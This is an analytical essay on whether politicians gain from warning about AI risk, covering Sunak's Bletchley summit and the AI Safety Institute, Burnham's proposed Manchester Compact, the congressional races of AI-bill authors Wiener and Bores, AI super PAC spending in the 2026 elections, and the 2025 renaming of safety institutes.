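In March 2023 Sunak's government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI regulation, traces both the AI Safety Institute and the Bletchley summit to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which made people doubt that light regulation of AI's uses would be enough. Well-known scientists then issued public warnings, and in May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction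 from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Sunak met those three company heads at Downing Street on 24 May, and his office mentioned "existential threats" in its account of the meeting. On 7 June, in Washington, he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The following week he told a London technology conference that he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of AI safety regulation. He also had policies ready, since the taskforce he had announced in April could easily become a testing body and Blair's think tank was calling for a national AI laboratory.

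Labour led Sunak's Conservatives by roughly 15 to 20 points in most polls in 2023, and an election was due by January 2025. On 19 October, the Conservatives lost two safe seats. A week later, Sunak gave a speech on AI at the Royal Society, in which he announced the AI Safety Institute and listed dangers including biological weapons and the possible extinction of humanity.

Sunak risked being humiliated in front of the people whose respect he wanted if few leaders came to the summit. On the morning of the speech, less than a week before the summit, Kamala Harris had only just confirmed that she would come, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, still had not, according to *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (Gill, 2023). Matthew Gill, writing for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, doubted that a prime minister near the end of his term had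 the standing to convene the world's leaders.

Both of them came. In a second article, *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill listed what the summit had produced besides its declaration. Governments had agreed to test models, developers had agreed to submit them, and the British institute would be permanent. Countries would set up an expert panel modelled on the one that assesses climate science. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent modern AI, would chair a report on the state of AI science, with a secretariat in Britain. South Korea and France would host further summits. Gill thought that two weeks earlier all this would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible.

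### A legacy project?

Before the summit, critics complained of a narrow guest list and a doom-laden focus on hypothetical risks. Gill admired the attempt but also set out the critics' suspicions about its motives. With perhaps less than a year left in office, Sunak might have concluded that AI was his best chance of a lasting legacy and a welcome distraction from duller problems at home. Another motive was to show that Britain, now outside the European Union, could offer something more flexible than EU rules, although Gill pointed out that leaving such a large market also made Britain's example less influential.

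Sunak then helped the critics' case by interviewing Elon Musk in front of an audience. He did not challenge Musk's prediction that work would become optional, and he even asked for Musk's approval of the decision to invite China. Gill wrote that outsiders might think the spectacle devalued the office of prime minister.

Ciaran Martin, the former cyber-security chief, called the interview silly but defended the summit in his article for the Blavatnik School of Government. His main argument was that there would probably have been no summit if Sunak had not held one, since nobody had asked countries to bid for it as they do for the Olympics. Martin recalled that governments and companies had never held such a conversation in the early days of the internet, and that cyberattacks are a continuing consequence. He also thought it a coup for Sunak that other countries had let Britain take the lead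 on governing AI only a few years after the height of the Brexit crisis. Newspapers wrote that the US government had upstaged Sunak by publishing its own AI policy on the eve of the summit, but Martin thought Sunak might have forced the Americans to hurry.

His defence can be right even if the critics are right about Sunak's motives, because a summit held to secure a legacy can still be useful. The critics need to show what a prime minister without that motive would have done differently, and this is the weakest part of their case. They could point out that Sunak convened the summit before his own government had decided how to regulate AI, as someone with a year left in office would, but someone who thought the danger urgent would have hurried too.

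Their case is a bit stronger on why he chose AI. In the same autumn, Sunak proposed raising the legal age for buying tobacco by one year every year, so that today's children could never buy it. The benefits of that policy would also come long after he left office. He seems to have been looking for causes people would remember, and AI suited him because he had studied in Silicon Valley and liked the company of entrepreneurs.

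This still doesn't establish that he exaggerated. Sunak's speech began with AI's benefits, and he said there was no cause for alarm yet. In its discussion paper, the government called a loss of public trust in the technology "the overarching risk", because it would deny people the benefits. A government trying to frighten people would be unlikely to choose that risk. Martin thought Sunak's message faltered in balancing the dangers and benefits, and quoted a newspaper headline that mocked him for warning against alarmism while comparing AI with nuclear war. Sunak's interests, if they affected what he said, gave him reason to present enough danger to justify a summit and enough hope to please investors and his own party.

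### What he got back

Votes were the least likely gain for Sunak. In January 2023 he asked voters to judge him on five pledges, covering inflation, growth, debt, hospital waiting lists and small boats crossing the Channel. None mentioned AI. Gill wrote before the summit that it was "hardly likely to be a significant vote-winner", and afterwards that the electorate would hardly notice its success. In July 2024 the Conservatives won 121 of the 650 seats, the worst result in their history. AI barely came up in the campaign, so the result doesn't show whether warnings can win votes. But AI's near absence from the campaign makes it hard to believe that a competent politician took up the issue to win them.

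The legacy is much easier to find. In October 2023 Gill proposed judging the gamble by whether, in three years' time, Britain was at the forefront of an international network and secretariat that set the global agenda on AI. He declared success in a second article within weeks, although the three years did not end until October 2026.

By then Britain had most of the network. Other countries had copied the institute, the summits had continued, and Bengio's report had become a regular publication. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described AISI as a model for governments facing the same risks. AISI's finding that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses brought enquiries from abroad, and Liz Kendall planned to work more closely with France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security,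 minister says* (2026). In July Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (2026) said Britain's AI-safety research was increasing its influence.

Sunak had less success in setting the global agenda. Gill had warned that Britain's influence might already have peaked, since most leading AI companies are American and China is far richer than Britain. The American government has since taken its own course on AI, and Britain could not stop it. Sunak passed about half of Gill's test, which is still a much larger legacy than most prime ministers leave after 20 months.

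Investment is the hardest gain to measure. OpenAI announced in June 2023 that its first foreign office would be in London, three weeks after Sunak announced the summit. But London already had Google DeepMind and many of the researchers OpenAI wanted to hire. In February 2025, under Labour, Anthropic and the British government agreed to explore AI in public services. Sunak may have helped make Britain attractive to these companies, though nobody can say how much.

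### The jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft

Gill mentioned, a little sceptically, that some people thought Sunak might want a job in Silicon Valley. In autumn 2025 Sunak became a part-time senior adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft while remaining an MP. Former ministers had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), a watchdog that looked for signs that a new job might be a reward for favours done in office.

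ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), its letter about Anthropic, concluded that nobody could reasonably see the post as such a reward. Sunak had taken no decisions specific to the company, and the Cabinet Office confirmed that it knew of none. He had met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the round table of May 2023, but never one to one. He told ACOBA that Anthropic approached him only after he had stopped leading his party.

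Sunak had driven the summit and launched the institute, and the committee accepted that people could see these as helping a company like Anthropic. It also worried that Anthropic would appear to have gained unfair access to ministers by hiring him at a time of heavy lobbying over AI rules. It therefore barred him, for two years after he left office, from lobbying the government for Anthropic, contacting it on the company's behalf or advising on government contracts. Those restrictions ended in July 2026, but a ban on using confidential information from his time in office has no end date.

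Sunak said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a numeracy charity he founded with his wife. He made a similar promise about Microsoft, saying he would not "personally financially benefit", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK ex-PM Sunak lands roles at Microsoft, Anthropic*. The register of MPs' interests published by UK Parliament (2026) lists an agreement for £373,000 under the Anthropic post. It also lists one for £741,735 from 9 October 2025. Microsoft is probably the payer, because his post there began that day, according to Beyond the Vote's *Register of interests* (2026).

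GAIN is therefore true in a limited sense. Sunak and his wife were already among the richest people in Britain, and the money goes to charity, but he has gained interesting work and a role near the centre of an industry he admires. ACOBA's finding is evidence against a bargain with Anthropic, but it does not rule out that he hoped, as prime minister, for a warm welcome in California without having a particular employer in mind.

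Other politicians' careers make even that look doubtful. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, joined Facebook in 2018, and George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI in 2025. Neither had campaigned in office about the dangers of AI. Sunak himself returned to his old bank, Goldman Sachs, a few months before he joined the AI companies. British politicians of his rank get such offers whether or not they have warned about AI. A minister who wanted to please technology companies could also have done so more safely by praising them and promising light rules, without mentioning extinction.

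### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Burnham showed little interest in AI before he became prime minister on 20 July 2026. On 3 July, in *The six principles of AI*, the columnist John Naughton wondered whether Burnham had thought much about it, remarked that "he's been keeping it to himself", and then wrote him a speech on the subject (Naughton, 2026). After talking to people in Burnham's circle, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that AI was not a priority. Burnham's advisers hoped to use it in public services and to spread its economic benefits beyond London. Manthorpe asked whether this attitude would survive an "AI shock".

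It lasted about two months. In September Burnham told reporters that warnings from people who knew the technology had made him think again, though he didn't want to be a "doom-monger". *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he offered Britain as an "honest broker" between the United States, China and the EU, and said he would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a worldwide agreement. His first speech to the United Nations and an AI defence partnership with the United States followed (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*).

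On 30 November Burnham named the agreement the "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office said would rest on four guardrails. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The fourth guardrail is broader, that the public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that criminals can't get hold of it. Leaders would meet in Manchester in November 2027 (Barker 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*), although Burnham conceded that the world couldn't wait that long to act. He had been mayor of Greater Manchester for nine years, so the name would tie the subject to him personally.

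Burnham also had an example in Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who built much of his reputation abroad by bringing rich countries together on financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes Burnham as hoping to repeat this with AI. Brown lost the next general election, a year after his London summit, which suggests that such diplomacy can improve a leader's legacy without winning votes.

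| | Sunak in 2023 | Burnham in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest date for the next election | January 2025 | August 2029 |
| Earlier interest in AI | A long-standing enthusiast for technology | Little that he had made public |
| Events beforehand | ChatGPT and public warnings by scientists | Security incidents at AI companies and a cyberattack on a ministry |
| Technical advice | Company heads and outside scientists | AISI, as well as company heads |
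| Stage | A summit he created | A G20 presidency that came to Britain by rotation |
| Domestic law | Postponed until the risks were clearer | Postponed in favour of an international agreement |

The last row has drawn the most criticism. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that keeping the promise would be good politics as well as good policy. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham has put an international agreement first, despite pressure in Parliament for stronger oversight at home. In October, Breese complained in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that ministers wanted to lead the world while still arguing about how far rules should go and which risks they should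 cover. Gill had made nearly the same complaint about Sunak's government, saying it was trying to "run before it can walk".

A self-interested prime minister would probably choose to hold a summit before introducing a bill. A summit brings attention at once and costs British companies nothing, whereas a bill provokes opposition and takes up months of Parliament's time. But this order can also be defended on policy grounds, because most frontier models come from American companies, and a British law could control their sale in Britain much more easily than their development in California.

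### Incentives or evidence

Party affiliation explains very little about which politicians emphasised AI risk. Sunak, a Conservative, and Burnham, who is Labour, both made it central to their diplomacy. Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister elected in 2024, had AISI's test results and a manifesto promise to act on them, but his government talked mostly about growth.

Evidence of AI risk explains why Burnham chose AI, and so how he differed from Starmer, better than the G20 presidency does. A host needs a theme, but Burnham already knew in June and July 2026 that he would probably be chairing the G20 within six months. He had the same chance of a legacy then as in November, yet his team did not treat AI as a priority. His position changed after the attack on Hugging Face, the resignation of a researcher at Anthropic and then the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. AISI was not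 his only source. The Straits Times noted that the National Cyber Security Centre had told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on vital infrastructure within two years, and that the Bank of England had also raised risks from frontier models. The presidency explains why his answer took the form of a compact.

The same events that gave Burnham better evidence also made AI a bigger story, so a leader who cared only about attention would have changed his mind at about the same time. Becoming prime minister makes his motives even harder to judge, because it gave him confidential briefings and international prominence in the same week. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since July. According to Enikos, better-informed colleagues scorned this in their WhatsApp messages, and he admitted that he had needed persuading to give AI its own minister in the Cabinet.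 Those colleagues had presumably found the evidence good enough for some time. If they were right, evidence alone had not changed his mind, and it took some mixture of office, publicity and a crisis to do so.

This fits Kingdon's account, in which good evidence can go unused for years until a policy window opens. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, applied a similar idea to AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026). They argued in March that a crisis could lead to global coordination, and recommended ways to prepare for one.

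Burnham is less of an entrepreneur than Sunak, though. AI was hardly a neglected issue by November 2026, and he did not have to create his own forum or worry about whether people would attend. He also inherited the institute whose letter he read out. Sunak had put his time and reputation into a body that would go on producing evidence after he left, and one result was that Burnham, a Labour prime minister with no particular interest in AI, received a four-page warning about it. The explanations therefore overlap, because the evidence Burnham was given came partly from an institution that Sunak may have founded for the sake of his legacy.

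Burnham's political gain now depends largely on the United States and China. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argued that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on preventing a loss of control over AI, but that it needs both countries on board. The G20 works by consensus, and Trump has called warnings of an existential threat from AI a "HOAX". Burnham could probably get every member to sign something vague, as Sunak did with the countries at Bletchley, and claim a success in his home city. Or he could seek the independent checks he has proposed from a smaller "coalition of the willing". That would suggest he cared more about the policy than the publicity, but without the United States and China, the coalition would leave out nearly all the companies whose models worry him.

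## Legislators and voters: does warning about AI win elections?

Sunak and Burnham both took up AI with little prospect of winning votes by it. Legislators are a better test of whether warnings bring votes, because some who wrote AI safety laws have since run for another office. The legislators who wrote the best-known of these laws, in California and New York, both ran for Congress in 2026. One won and the other lost, but neither race was much of a test of their views on AI.

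### Worry and salience

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they decide how to vote. Most people may worry about something and still vote on prices or immigration. A politician who wants votes therefore needs to know how many people would change their vote over AI, which is usually far fewer than the number who tell pollsters they worry about it.

Polls show that many Americans worry about AI. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, half were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In an NBC News poll of March 2026, 57 per cent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). But when the polling firm Blue Rose Research measured the importance of 39 issues among more than 6,000 respondents,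 AI ranked 29th. It had risen faster than any other issue, though, so the ranking may not last.

British polling has a similar gap. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for Control AI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI. Sixty per cent favoured outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans", and 87 per cent wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. But it is easy to support a ban in a survey, and the question did not make anyone choose between AI and other concerns such as hospital waiting lists. The polling company Ipsos regularly asks roughly 1,000 people to name the most important issues facing Britain, without giving them a list. Immigration, the economy and the health service dominated the answers in 2025, and far fewer people named AI.

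A little arithmetic shows why salience matters so much. Let s be the share of voters who decide on AI alone, and p the share of those voters who choose the candidate who warns about it. If they would otherwise have split evenly between two candidates, the issue changes that candidate's lead by:

s(2p − 1)

If 3 per cent of voters base their vote on AI and 80 per cent of them prefer the candidate who warns about it, that candidate's lead grows by 1.8 percentage points. That could decide a very close race but very few others. If both candidates hold the same views on AI, these voters split about evenly and the gain is about zero, however much they care about the issue.

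### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, wrote SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener then introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it a year after the veto.

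Wiener then ran for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. He led the June primary with 40.7 per cent (Mission Local, 2026). California sends the top two candidates to the general election regardless of party, so he faced another Democrat, Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Chan conceded the day after the election, with Wiener leading the count by 55.5 per cent to 44.5 (Zhou and Rivano Barros, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026).

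AI groups mostly helped Wiener indirectly. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists no direct spending by AI super PACs in Wiener's district, but it records that Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger AI safeguards, gave $3.5 million to Abundant Future, a super PAC that backed him. Abundant Future's other donors included Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, and Garry Tan, a venture capitalist. By early in the general-election campaign, the super PAC had spent about $1.3 million supporting Wiener and $0.9 million opposing Chan, according to Citation Needed.

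Scott Wiener campaigned on AI, but hardly on its catastrophic risks. His campaign's *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026) opened under the heading "AI That Benefits Everyone". It presented him as the first American legislator to show he could take on Big Tech and pass AI guardrails, and promised to spread the technology's benefits. Voters also heard a great deal about other issues. The Intercept (2026) reported that he opposed two wealth taxes, one on California's billionaires and the other on San Francisco's wealthiest businesses. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (2026), he lost the leadership of the legislature's Jewish caucus over his statement that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza.

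Wiener's record on AI was not even a clear advantage. Saikat Chakrabarti, a rival in the primary, accused him of watering down his own legislation after meeting industry lobbyists, and said the "AI lobby" was now bankrolling him as a reward, according to New India Abroad. Chakrabarti could attack him over AI money even though Wiener had written an AI safety law and much of the money came from people who wanted stricter rules. The attack didn't help Chakrabarti much. By mid-May his campaign had cost about $8.85 million, or $211 for each vote he eventually won. Wiener and his supporters had spent $5.86 million, or roughly $61 a vote.

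Wiener had represented San Francisco in the state Senate since 2016 and would have been a strong candidate without either bill. His election doesn't show whether AI won him votes, lost him votes or made no difference. It does at least show that a politician can write strict AI laws and still win election in the city where many AI companies are based.

### Alex Bores in Manhattan

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and former computer engineer, sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report incidents. In 2026 he ran for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, promising to pursue AI regulation in Congress as well. The primary was the real contest because Democrats have a 7-to-1 advantage in the district, according to the West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in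 Crowded Race*.

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation, made Bores its main target. Its donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First's network spent more than that to help him, though reports differ on the amount. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) gives $13 million for one of its super PACs, and Stan gives about $15 million. City & State New York (2026) puts the total at around $18 million by including a super PAC funded by Larsen, and Rogelberg puts it at $19 million.

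Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman. With 85 per cent of the vote counted, Lasher led by 39 per cent to 35, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). A later count in the West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is "the Fight of Our Time"* gave Bores 34 per cent.

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, wanted a moratorium on building data centres, and promised after winning to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores, so his victory was not a defeat for warnings about AI. A voter who cared only about AI safety had little reason to prefer either man, and p in the formula above was probably close to one half. Lasher also had the support of the governor and of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman he used to work for, which gave voters who trusted Nadler's judgement a good reason to choose Lasher. Michael Bloomberg,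 a former mayor, contributed $10 million to help him.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. According to Newsday, he became nationally known as the underdog the technology industry wanted to crush. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him close to winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, June 2026). Calvin is an ally, and Bores also had at least $13 million of friendly advertising, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the backlash. The two networks disagreed even during the campaign, when each gave a journalist a poll in March suggesting that its own advertisements were working (Transformer, *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*).

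| | Wiener | Bores |
|---|---|---|
| AI law | SB 53 in California | RAISE Act in New York |
| Deciding contest | General election against another Democrat | Democratic primary |
| Result | Won, 55.5% to 44.5% when Chan conceded | Lost, about 34% to 39% |
| AI-related money in support | $3.5 million given to a friendly super PAC | About $13–19 million, depending on the count |
| AI-related money in opposition | No direct spending on Transformer's list | About $8 million |
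| Risk of losing the seat to a Republican | None, since both finalists were Democrats | Very small |

The timing of the two bills is some evidence against INFLUENCE, the claim that the prospect of a gain shaped the warning. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024, and Bores introduced the RAISE Act in early 2025. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and Public First some months later, so neither man could have been seeking Public First's money when he wrote his bill. Both may still have hoped for publicity. Wiener had been preparing a run for Pelosi's seat since 2023, and an ambitious state senator has reason to pick a subject that newspapers outside California will cover.

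Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to, and made the industry's political money an issue in his campaign for the state Senate. He won in June. Utah Republicans usually take a real risk when they defy a Republican president, so Fiefia's bill is better evidence of conviction than a similar bill from a Democrat in Manhattan. One state Senate race isn't enough to show that the bill helped him.

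### What the super PACs bought

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a count that Stan cites. Leading the Future and Public First both had excellent results for much of the year. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost, and two were still awaiting theirs, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's.

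These records are mostly a result of choosing candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, illustrated the method with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's largest super PAC, which the AI networks used as their model. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

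The AI networks mostly avoided contested general elections in the autumn. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to these races. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for and against Bores. Observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

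Politicians who promised growth and light rules did badly in close races. Most Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost. But 2026 was a good year for Democrats, who won control of Congress, and a Republican with no views on AI would probably have struggled in the same places. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine defeats for the two industries' side in the first twelve competitive races called, but most of the $250 million came from cryptocurrency companies. Candidates who favored light rules did very well in safe seats. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wants to make CAISI permanent, received about $400,000 of support from "pro-innovation" super PACs and won. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, received nearly $600,000 of support from them and also won.

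"Pro-safety" super PACs backed the winner in at least one unusual race. They spent $712,000 opposing Jimmy Gomez, a sitting Democratic congressman in Los Angeles, and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzales-Torres, who beat him. This looks like a stronger result than another victory in a safe seat, because incumbents rarely lose. Whether AI played a part depends on what the advertisements were about, and super PACs often attack an opponent on whatever issue polls best.

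For a politician choosing a position on AI, the more reliable gain may be the money. By June, "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million on the elections and "pro-innovation" groups $22 million, so candidates on each side had well-funded support. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator who writes a strict AI bill can expect Leading the Future to attack and Public First to help. If he is right, the spending could change what legislators say about AI even if voters never think about the issue.

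### Data centres, jobs and children

Voters made a clear decision about AI on the day of the November 2026 midterms, but the decision was about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited anger over data centres with helping Democrats in important races.

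The 40 ballot results are much better evidence of what people will vote on than a poll about worry, because people voted on data centres directly and did not have to weigh them against a candidate's views on health care or taxes. But the results provide very little evidence about fear of catastrophe, because the measures were about local construction. A person who wasn't worried about superintelligence could vote against a data centre because of its water use or its effect on electricity bills. Someone who feared superintelligence could also vote for one if it brought jobs to the town and the company would otherwise build it in the next county.

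Opposing data centres does not always win elections. In Utah's Republican primary in June, state legislator Karianne Lisonbee made Congressman Blake Moore's position on a huge proposed data centre a central issue. Moore did not oppose the project. He stressed its importance for national security and said local communities should have a say over water, and he won.

People can also oppose a data centre without framing AI as a risk, because they may say nothing about what the models can do. Lasher's victory speech fell between the two. He said he would not take his cues from the AI companies in protecting "our kids, our jobs, our environment", a list that includes two of the most common everyday worries and leaves out pathogens and loss of control. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group, combined all these concerns when he told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public anger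 at the data centres and at systems that might "automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Many voters probably combine them too. If so, a politician who wanted votes would do best to talk about electricity bills and children, and mention extinction rarely or not at all.

That makes it harder to explain the warnings in earlier sections as attempts to win votes. Burnham's warning of a tipping point and Sunak's remarks on extinction concerned the part of the subject whose appeal to voters is least proven. A prime minister who had read the American results and cared only about the next election would have campaigned on data centres instead.

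### Bills and bans as position-taking

Legislators can gain from a bill that never passes. Besides credit claiming, which came up in connection with Sunak, Mayhew described position-taking, in which legislators are rewarded for making public statements that voters or supporters like. A congresswoman who introduces a bill to ban a pesticide can tell her constituents about it even if no committee ever considers it.

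*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes the three main proposals to regulate frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had revised her FRONTIER Act. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none had become law.

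The first two sponsors were probably not seeking votes. Trahan represents a safely Democratic district, and Schiff won a full term in 2024, so he does not face voters again until 2030. Schiff might still want national attention or donors' approval, and both sponsors may simply think the bills are needed. The Republican backer of the SAFE AI Act took a greater political risk, since President Trump has dismissed warnings of an existential threat from AI.

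More than 70 British parliamentarians, about one in twenty members of the two Houses, have gone further than any of these bills and asked for a ban on superintelligence. Signing such a request takes little time, and members of the House of Lords can't be doing it for votes because they never stand for election. MPs could be, since YouGov found that 60 per cent of the public liked the idea, but it would be an odd way to seek votes when so few people name AI as an important issue.

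A sponsor's actions after the announcement are better evidence of motive. A legislator who wants a law will accept a weaker bill that can pass, while one who only wants to take a position has no reason to compromise, because a bold bill makes a better headline. Wiener gave up much of SB 1047 to get SB 53, and Chakrabarti criticized the result as "practically meaningless". This suggests that Wiener cared about the policy, though passing a law also gave him something to claim credit for.

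### How to test whether warnings win votes

Election results are poor evidence of whether warning about AI wins votes, because candidates who warn about AI also differ from their opponents in many other ways. In July, Axios judged in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone, and the November results did little to change that picture.

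A survey experiment could separate the effect of a candidate's AI message from the effects of everything else about the candidate. A researcher would show people descriptions of two invented candidates and randomly vary details such as each candidate's party, experience, economic views and AI message. Some candidates would warn of catastrophe, some would talk about jobs and children, some would oppose data centres, some would promise growth with light rules, and some would not mention AI. Because the messages are assigned at random, a difference in support between them would have to come from the messages.

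The effects are probably small, so the survey would have to be large. If each person judged one candidate, the survey would need about 4,400 people for each message, or roughly 22,000 for all five, to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a three-point difference between two messages. Asking each person to make several choices would reduce that number considerably.

In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. But people remained more concerned about the immediate harms throughout. The experiments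 measured concern, not voting, so they don't show whether a candidate who gave the same warning would gain votes.

Even the right survey would exaggerate the effect, because every respondent reads the message, while most people in a real campaign would miss it. To avoid this problem, a campaign could run a field experiment, sending leaflets about AI to a randomly chosen half of its precincts and leaflets about something else to the rest, then comparing the official results. The two super PAC networks were well placed to try this in Manhattan, where they spent $21.3 million on one primary and, in March, disagreed about who was winning.

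## The 2025 retreat from the word "safety", and what it shows about the theory

In 2025 the British and American governments both took "safety" out of the names of their testing institutes. The summits that Sunak started had already lost the word, and in 2026 Trump ordered his government to call the technology "Super Intelligence". If officials gain from warning about AI, they should want to keep doing it, so anyone who holds this theory has to explain why officials, or the politicians above them, dropped their best-known word for the danger.

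An AI institute's name, stated remit, actual work and budget can each change separately, so a new name doesn't prove that anything else has changed. Similarly, a council can rename its dog licensing office the Animal Welfare Office without hiring anyone, or stop inspecting kennels while keeping the old name.

### Paris, February 2025

Britain called the 2023 meeting at Bletchley the AI Safety Summit. South Korea called its May 2024 meeting the AI Seoul Summit and put innovation and inclusivity on the agenda alongside safety. France chose the title "AI Action Summit" later that year, while Joe Biden was still president, so the new American government can't have caused the change. Emmanuel Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, hosted more than 1,000 people in Paris. The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the central themes as innovation,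 investment, environmental sustainability and making AI accessible to all.

On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance said in a speech, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (R Street, *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*). He had come to talk about "AI opportunity". According to The Washington Times (2025), he added that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, but building power plants and chip factories would. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: keeping American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making the technology good for workers.

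Vance said he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", according to *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), but he was less careful about jobs. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* quotes him as saying that AI "will never replace human beings". Nobody had evidence in 2025 that it never would. Politicians can overstate reassurance as easily as danger, and a vice-president who wants investment has a reason to do so.

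More than 60 countries signed a joint statement in Paris, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025). Britain also refused, partly because its ministers thought the statement contained too little about national security. Three days later, they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

### Munich, three days later

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Vance attacked European governments over free speech at the same conference that day. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

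The same press release quoted Kyle as saying the institute's work "won't change". But it also announced a new criminal misuse team, to be run jointly with the Home Office, and closer work with the defence ministry's laboratory. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, supported Kyle's account, saying the focus had been on security from the start.

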